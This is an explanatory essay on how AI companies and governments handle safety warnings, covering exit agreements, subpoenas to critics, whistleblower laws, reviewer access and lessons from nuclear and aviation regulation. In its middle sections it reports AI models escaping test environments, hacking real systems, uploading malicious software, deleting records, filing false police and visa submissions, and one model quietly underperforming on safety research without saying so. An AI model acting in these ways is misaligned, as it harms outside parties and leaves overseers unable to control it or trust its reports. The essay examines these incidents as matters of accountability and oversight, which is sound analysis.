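Sharing data is risky because critics may use it to reach the opposite conclusion, as Wing did with the Columbia team's data. But other researchers could then compare the two analyses, which was impossible with the survey of pilots that NASA withheld. Answering a critic's claim means checking the numbers, as Arthur Tamplin did with Ernest Sternglass's estimate of infant deaths from fallout.

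Officials rarely say what would change their minds. A large German study found that children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of a nuclear plant had more than twice the usual risk of leukaemia. The researchers ruled out radiation as the cause because the doses were at least 1,000 times lower than natural background radiation. Wing and colleagues quote a British epidemiologist's summary of this reasoning at an earlier inquiry: "It couldn't have happened, so it didn't happen". The researchers may be right, but if the dose estimates settle the matter in advance, there was little point in counting the cases.

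The argument about nuclear plants in normal operation continues. *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts* reports more cancer among people who live closer to plants, especially older adults. Distance is a poor substitute for a measured dose, so this result alone should not change a regulator's view. But a regulator could say now that it would remeasure the doses if childhood leukaemia proved most common where recorded releases were highest.

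The NRC did something like this during the bubble scare. On Saturday night its exhausted staff wrote guidelines that matched possible events to evacuation distances, including a two-mile evacuation if the bubble was flammable. On Sunday afternoon the commissioners in Bethesda agreed to recommend that evacuation. But they had made their advice depend on the bubble being flammable, so they dropped the plan when Hendrie told them by telephone that it contained no free oxygen.

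## How have AI companies responded to warnings?

AI companies have responded to warnings in most of the ways that older industries did, but they also issue many of the warnings themselves. Their software, called models, can now write programs and use websites for hours without supervision. Critics fear that models will do harmful things nobody asked for, which specialists call misalignment, and that people may eventually lose control of much more capable models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Benton notes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). These companies design and run their models, so they face the choices of both a manufacturer and an operator.

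### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

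Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried his signature, though he may not have read the clause. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their shares. Altman was probably right that nobody had lost any, but the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out, and those it silenced left no record.

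Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had used similar promises in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that Anthropic had never tied the promises to shares, was removing them from its standard agreements, and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns.

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said a memo he had sent the board about weak security was part of the reason. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure, and accused him of leaking information. He replied that the leak was a harmless planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Both reasons could have played a part, and no court or inquiry has tested either account.

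In June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of whom worked or had worked at OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that tolerates open criticism;
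- no retaliation against employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. It did not address the last request, which is the hardest for any company to accept because it lets employees decide when the other channels have failed.

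OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the six other companies it graded had published theirs in full. Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety rules, and California now gives some AI employees legal protection. A published policy lets outsiders check who receives a complaint and what should happen next. It doesn't show whether managers listen, and neither did the existence of a helpline at the Japanese utility Chubu.

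### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, NBC News reported. At the time, OpenAI was defending a lawsuit over its plan to become a more conventional company, brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. One of the nonprofits was Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

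Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind it. He also said that subpoenas are a routine part of litigation and that deputies often deliver them. Encode and the Midas Project, another recipient, both said that Musk did not fund them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

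OpenAI's explanation fits the questions about money, because a court has good reason to want to know if one party to a lawsuit is paying an apparently independent group. It doesn't fit the demand for messages to legislators about a state safety bill, because the lawsuit concerned the company's structure. According to Calvin, OpenAI did not pursue the documents after Encode objected, which suggests that its lawyers could manage without them. Whatever OpenAI intended, subpoenas are a much heavier burden for a small group than for OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he might be risking his career by saying so.

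### An explanation withdrawn

The warnings of 2026 came largely from the companies' own tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring. That month it also disclosed that models under test had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment, and its agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

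Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure led the company to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercises wrongly and left the connection open.

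In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public library where most Python programmers get their code. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

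Anthropic revised its account of these incidents on 9 September.

| | Account of 30 July | Account of 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | About 141,000 transcripts | About 481 million, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review |
| Incidents | Three | Four, the extra one dating from January |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure | Models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |
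| Evidence about the models | Their written reasoning called the targets simulated | Experiments showed that this reasoning was a poor guide |

In the experiments, Anthropic's staff edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it partway through the incident. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The July explanation had therefore put too much of the blame on the faulty set-up. Anthropic corrected that explanation after six weeks, while the international advisers on Chernobyl took six years to correct their one-sided account.

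However, Anthropic had already given Congress the first version, writing that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later backed away from this letter, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis, which is a good reason to keep a first report short but not to state its conclusions confidently.

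In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of the model had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Knowing about the incident might not have changed METR's mind, because this version was unfinished and ran without the usual safeguards. Still, the late discovery shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence until somebody has searched for them.

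In response, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, and built software that blocks a model when it tries to break out of a test. When Anthropic replicated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, a rate Anthropic also called concerning.

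It also admitted that before the incidents, automatic checks had flagged faulty training exercises that might teach a model to cheat, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms.

### The police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It did notify each government agency concerned and brief the White House.

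On 18 July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before the company published its report. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the police's complaint that they had heard nothing for months. Anthropic probably took some of that time to find the tip, since it had generally checked only a sample of its test records, and only afterwards. But any delay after staff found the tip is hard to defend. The risk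 of exposing a website's weaknesses is a reason to withhold its name from the public, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the police department that received the tip.

According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), Anthropic then cut off live web access in all its internal tests. The remedy was quick and went well beyond the one form that had caused the complaint.

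### Reviewers without a veto

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models and lets METR review them. The reports are much more candid about their own weaknesses than the FAA's assurances about ValuJet were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". The report also disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run unmonitored and unrestricted, a lapse that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

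METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised its reasoning. In March it found that several supporting claims were weak. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating AI research, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

METR published its bluntest criticism on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their low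 estimate gives little reassurance, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR had much wider access for its next review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

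That reason is plausible. Someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI should not want to give every competitor a faster method. But the information is also commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell which motive mattered. METR could at least state that Anthropic had deleted material and describe in general terms what was missing. When Bayer labelled 2,000 pages as security secrets, the Chemical Safety Board had to pause its work and ask the Coast Guard what it was allowed to disclose.

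In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This may matter to the public because a threshold gives little warning if the company and its reviewer disagree about whether a model has passed it, and readers can't see most of the relevant evidence.

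In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, an outside evaluator, is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The last point is the most important, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while METR can influence Anthropic only by persuading or embarrassing it.

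METR also has social ties to AI companies. It works from a building that houses some of their staff, and Joe Benton joined it directly from Anthropic's safety team. It would be hard to find qualified reviewers without such ties, which was also Harold Macmillan's excuse for the Windscale inquiry in 1957. But Anthropic has done more than Macmillan to offset the problem. Its agreement with METR about the hacking incidents lets employees share confidential information with the investigators, which meets a small part of the last request in the 2024 letter.

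Google, Meta and OpenAI have also admitted reviewers, joining Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the four companies had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

### A release withheld and a model that held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of its own test results. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Few firms in the older cases did anything comparable. Boeing, for example, kept delivering the 737 MAX after its own review called the flight-control software a safety issue. OpenAI released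 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short, but the company could not have been sure of that when it shelved the earlier model.

On 4 November OpenAI reported a problem that it could probably have kept to itself. When staff used an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, for safety research, they saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and changed only how it described their purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work would make AI more capable, but about 10% when told it would make AI safer. It did not mention that it was doing worse work. An older model showed essentially no gap.

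*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* links a model's underperformance to ethical doubts it expressed. Some safety research involves teaching a model to do something bad, such as evading a monitor, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many such cases. The company's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and it did not find the exact cause. AI companies increasingly use models for safety research, so a model that quietly does poor work can make a safety method look worse than it is or leave a flaw undiscovered.

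OpenAI's response was close to ideal. Its staff noticed a problem, researchers tested it with a fair comparison, and the company published the numbers and acknowledged what it could not explain.

### Agreeing with the critics

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February the company dropped its promises to pause on its own if it could not show that its models were safe. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Some signatories want faster AI development, so the group may not agree on what a safe company would do.

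Amodei had answered similar charges in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin, the campaigner whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. He called Calvin's criticism constructive and honest, and said that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. He agreed that the company could have handled some things better, including the letter to Congress. But he defended dropping the promises to pause, saying that Anthropic needed flexibility. He argued that the company can raise standards across the industry only if it remains a leader. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons.

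This is a much better way to treat a critic than sending a deputy to his door. But Amodei's main argument is hard to test, and it would justify nearly any decision to keep going, whatever the critics found. If Anthropic stays at the front and other companies adopt its safety practices, that supports him, but Anthropic's presence may also make them race harder.

At Anthropic, Amodei has written an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Benton reports that Evan Hubinger, his former manager there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Nuclear, aviation and chemical firms rarely issued such warnings about their own products. General Electric told the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s that the agency was overlooking small mishaps, but the company's executives did not say that reactors might end civilisation.

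A company whose leaders say such things can hardly dismiss its critics as alarmists, but it can agree with them in general while resisting their specific demands. Anthropic supports a verifiable slowdown across the industry, which depends on governments and competitors, while keeping its freedom to continue alone. This position may be sincere, since a company that stops on its own could lose its place to a less careful one. Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped in this way. Warnings can also help a company by making its product sound powerful, so it is better to judge the company by what it gives up than by the concern it expresses.

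### Candour or control?

These disclosures may show a candour that older industries lacked, a company's control over what the public learns and when, or both at once. Anthropic, for example, chose to report its hacking incidents and decided which explanation Congress heard first.

These disclosures differ in whether anyone else could have revealed the facts. Hugging Face knew that somebody had hacked it, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the first to report that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 11 weeks later. A company gets only modest credit for disclosing what a victim or a government might disclose anyway. OpenAI's report on safety research is better evidence of candour, because nobody outside the company was likely to notice what it disclosed.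 So is Anthropic's admission that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing.

The direction of the corrections would also help. If first accounts are honest but hurried, later ones should sometimes make an incident look less serious. Anthropic's September revision made its incidents look worse, but that is only one case. If a company's first five explanations all turned out too reassuring, and honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be

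(1/2)^5 ≈ 3%.

The comparison should cover explanations and not the number of incidents, because a longer search can only add to the number.

The best evidence would be the company's internal list of serious incidents, reviewed by someone the company can't dismiss or overrule. The reviewer could pick 20 entries at random and check whether the company told the people affected. If the company had hidden a quarter of its incidents, the chance that the sample would include none of the hidden ones would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. If it had hidden only one in 50, the chance would be about 67%, so the check would expose frequent concealment but could easily miss a single hidden incident. The check also depends on staff having recorded the incidents. The documents that the Federal Trade Commission is now demanding from AI companies might provide some of this evidence.

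Companies could settle part of the question themselves by publishing deleted evidence once it is too old to help a competitor. If Anthropic released the material behind METR's November assessment in a year or so, readers could check whether the deletions had protected research methods or hidden bad news. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out the more basic problem that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Even a reviewer with every document would need to know what the company was claiming and what result would show the claim was wrong.

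## What can governments do with warnings about AI?

Governments can protect people who warn about AI, give them somewhere to report, and make companies disclose what they know. Several governments were doing some of this by December 2026, but the new American state laws mostly concern extreme dangers, and the White House has relied on voluntary promises.

### Who can warn, and about what

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the most powerful models. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the law to concerns that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies had raised. The table compares SB 53 with the other main laws and a bill in Congress.

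| Law | People it protects | What they can report | Where they can report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to investigate | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | None, but the state's general whistleblower law applies | Under the general law, illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
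| EU AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a link through work | Breaches of the act | The EU's AI Office, national authorities or the employer | Channel open since November 2025, protection since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial danger | Federal officials, Congress or the employer | A bill that Congress has not passed |

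The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before anything had gone wrong, few employees could be confident that their company was risking a catastrophe. They may find it easier to report that the company has broken the act itself, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This covers some false reassurances, but not statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

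Employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's protections are narrower than New York's. An insider may therefore be better protected in New York than in California, although New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. Companies must send monthly updates to whoever uses it and a quarterly summary to directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Managers at the Japanese utility Chubu could dismiss warnings for years, and a rule like this would at least have brought them to the board. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*,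 Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights, but thinks the protections as a whole fall short.

European law goes furthest in protecting people who go public. It protects them if the authorities have not acted on their report within three months (six in some cases), or if the danger is imminent. This resembles the boldest request in the open letter that AI employees published in 2024, but the protection covers only reports about breaches of the law. It may also do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco, who can write to the AI Office but would probably have to fight a dismissal under American law.

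The federal bill would fill much of that gap, because it covers dangers that break no law and sets no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. If it does not pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Promises and subpoenas

The White House signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

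In December the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies themselves will write the standards that the auditors need to audit against, up to a month after hiring them. Under the accord the auditors report to the board committee, so the public may never see their findings.

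The administration took a harder line on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. One had submitted 19 visa applications to the State Department in August and another in May. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the task force's statement did not define an incident or explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

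The state laws define reportable incidents narrowly. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will give them 72 hours. These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they give it no reason to search its records for one.

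The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to hand over records. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive practices, so it is better placed to show that a company misled its customers than that a model is dangerous. The Boeing case suggests that investigating deception can still be valuable, since the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of misleading statements also revealed what Boeing knew about the 737 MAX.

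On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control of AI covering independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. His office said that Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents is an encouraging precedent, since governments adopted it only five months after Chernobyl. But Swedish monitors had detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet Union announced the accident, whereas a concealed AI incident might leave nothing for neighbouring countries to detect.

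### What the older industries have that AI lacks

Nuclear power and aviation eventually got regulators with no duty to promote them. The United States has no such regulator for AI. The Super Intelligence Force exists to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), and it also tells companies to report their failures. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have. The force adopted a charter later in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is one of its leaders, so the official in charge of the subpoenas also helps run a body that promotes the industry.

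The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department and has no power to stop a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says the centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report to the White House informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Supporters say closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. They could also make it easier to hide an unwelcome test result, and outsiders can't check for that while the centre isn't publishing its research.

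The EU's AI Office comes closer to a real regulator, since it can demand information from AI companies and fine them. But it must also encourage AI in Europe, so it too has a dual mandate.

No country has a clear AI counterpart to the NTSB, which can demand evidence after a crash. METR investigated Anthropic's hacking incidents because Anthropic agreed. The British government's AI Security Institute revealed one set of incidents, but those happened in its own tests. This gap is the easiest to fill. An investigator issues no licences and cannot delay a product, so even a government that opposes regulation could create one.

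The European and Californian channels partly resemble confidential reporting. They can protect a person's name, but they mostly collect accusations against a company. Unlike a pilot who reports to NASA, an AI engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet has no way to admit the mistake with some immunity and warn engineers at rival companies. Starting in 2027, California is supposed to publish yearly anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, but these would be too slow for an urgent flaw.

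AI companies must publish more about their plans than about incidents. Under California's SB 53, they must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model, while catastrophic risk assessments and incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). Outsiders can therefore read a company's plans but can't count its failures the way researchers counted unplanned outages at American reactors.

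### Is AI more like an airliner or a reactor?

Copying these arrangements would make sense only if AI is enough like the older industries. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, gives a good reason to ask which industry it resembles. Regulators commonly require a vital aircraft system to average at least a billion hours between failures. One system would have to run for about 114,000 years without failing to demonstrate this, so engineers test the parts and combine the results. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

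1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

But birds fly in flocks, and a flock can hit both engines. If just 1% of each engine's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance of losing both rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in a million. In the FAA's tests, engineers fire dead birds into a running engine, but experts still argue over which birds, how many and how fast. Downer concludes that no such calculation can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. His paradox is that airliners still turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict.

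His explanation is that regulators don't really depend on the calculations. Airliners fly so much that their safety record is meaningful evidence, and manufacturers change the designs so slowly that the record of an old model is a good guide to a new one. Investigators also study each crash for details that improve the next design. After two Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, for example, engineers learned that the corners of the windows had concentrated stress in the metal.

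Concorde departed from the usual design. Its first and only fatal crash came in 2000, and it made about 50,000 flights in total. If it had been as safe as American airliners were in the mid-1990s, the chance of any fatal crash in that many flights would have been about 3%. One crash can't establish a rate, but it supports Downer's view that Concorde was much less reliable.

Reactors have neither advantage, because there are too few of them and their designs vary so much that experience with one is little guide to another. Their regulators really do have to rely on tests and models, which is why Downer thinks nobody can know how likely a meltdown is.

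He may be too pessimistic about how much the nuclear industry can learn. American plants greatly reduced their unplanned outages, which, unlike meltdowns, are common enough to learn from. He may also be slightly too generous to aviation. The 737 MAX was a modified version of a familiar aircraft, but one new piece of software led to fatal crashes.

AI gets as much use as any airliner, but its designs change faster than a reactor's. If a model carried out a billion tasks a month for three months without a disaster, that record would show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fewer than one disaster per billion tasks. No reactor can produce evidence that strong in three months. But a model right at that limit would still cause a disaster every month on average, and the company may have replaced it by the end of the three months.

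The old record carries over only if the new model behaves like the last one, which isn't always the case. GPT-6 Astra, for example, quietly underperformed on safety research, which an older model almost never did. Most of the billion tasks would also be routine, so they would be little evidence of how a model would behave with control of a company's servers. AI therefore resembles aviation when we ask how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it resembles nuclear power when we ask whether a new model might escape human control.

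Developers have one advantage over both industries. They can replay an accident with different evidence, as Anthropic did after its hacking incidents, while a crash investigator can't do that with a pilot. Some of the lessons should carry over to later models, though Anthropic's newer models still misbehaved in repeated tests.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious AI warnings concern harms that have not happened. Nuclear critics also warned of meltdowns before one had occurred at a commercial plant, but both sides agreed on what a meltdown was and roughly how it would begin. AI researchers still disagree about whether a model could take control from people. If one did, there might be no inquiry to establish who had been right.

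AI also lacks an agreed precursor to count. An emergency reactor shutdown is obvious and staff log it, but a model's misconduct may go unnoticed among millions of transcripts, so a company that searches harder will appear more dangerous. If two companies each report ten unauthorised intrusions, but one searched all its records and the other only a tenth, the second probably had around a hundred. A useful measure would need a common definition, a standard search, and a count of how much work the models had done.

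Governments also want to win the AI race, which gives them a reason to play down bad news about their own companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such motives are not entirely new. Harold Macmillan, for example, had diplomatic reasons for withholding the Windscale report. The civil airline cases are a poorer guide, because no government thought that grounding ValuJet would give an advantage to a foreign rival.

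### The case against nuclear-style regulation

Many people who accept that AI is risky still think licensing it like a reactor would be a mistake. A reactor stays in one place, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it for download. The danger also depends on how a model is used, so bank or hospital regulators may understand it better than a central AI agency would. Licensing takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. Delays that hold up a useful medicine also harm people, as Germany's reactor closures probably did. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

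These are good objections to licensing every AI product. They are weaker against rules for the few companies that train the most powerful models, since that training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. They hardly apply to an accident investigator or a confidential reporting system, since neither requires anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

Downer's paper supports both sides. If tests can't establish that a reactor is extremely reliable, they can't establish it for a new AI model either, so a regulator that licensed one would be promising more than it knew. Officials might then defend the model with the circular argument they used for ValuJet. But tests can still show that a model is dangerous, as OpenAI's tests did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator could have the power to stop a release on such evidence without certifying that other models are safe.

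Downer also suggests that governments should study and prepare for the effects of a nuclear accident instead of relying on its low probability. For AI, that could mean rehearsing how to shut down a widely used model and deciding who would warn the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Governments could do this without first settling how likely a disaster is.
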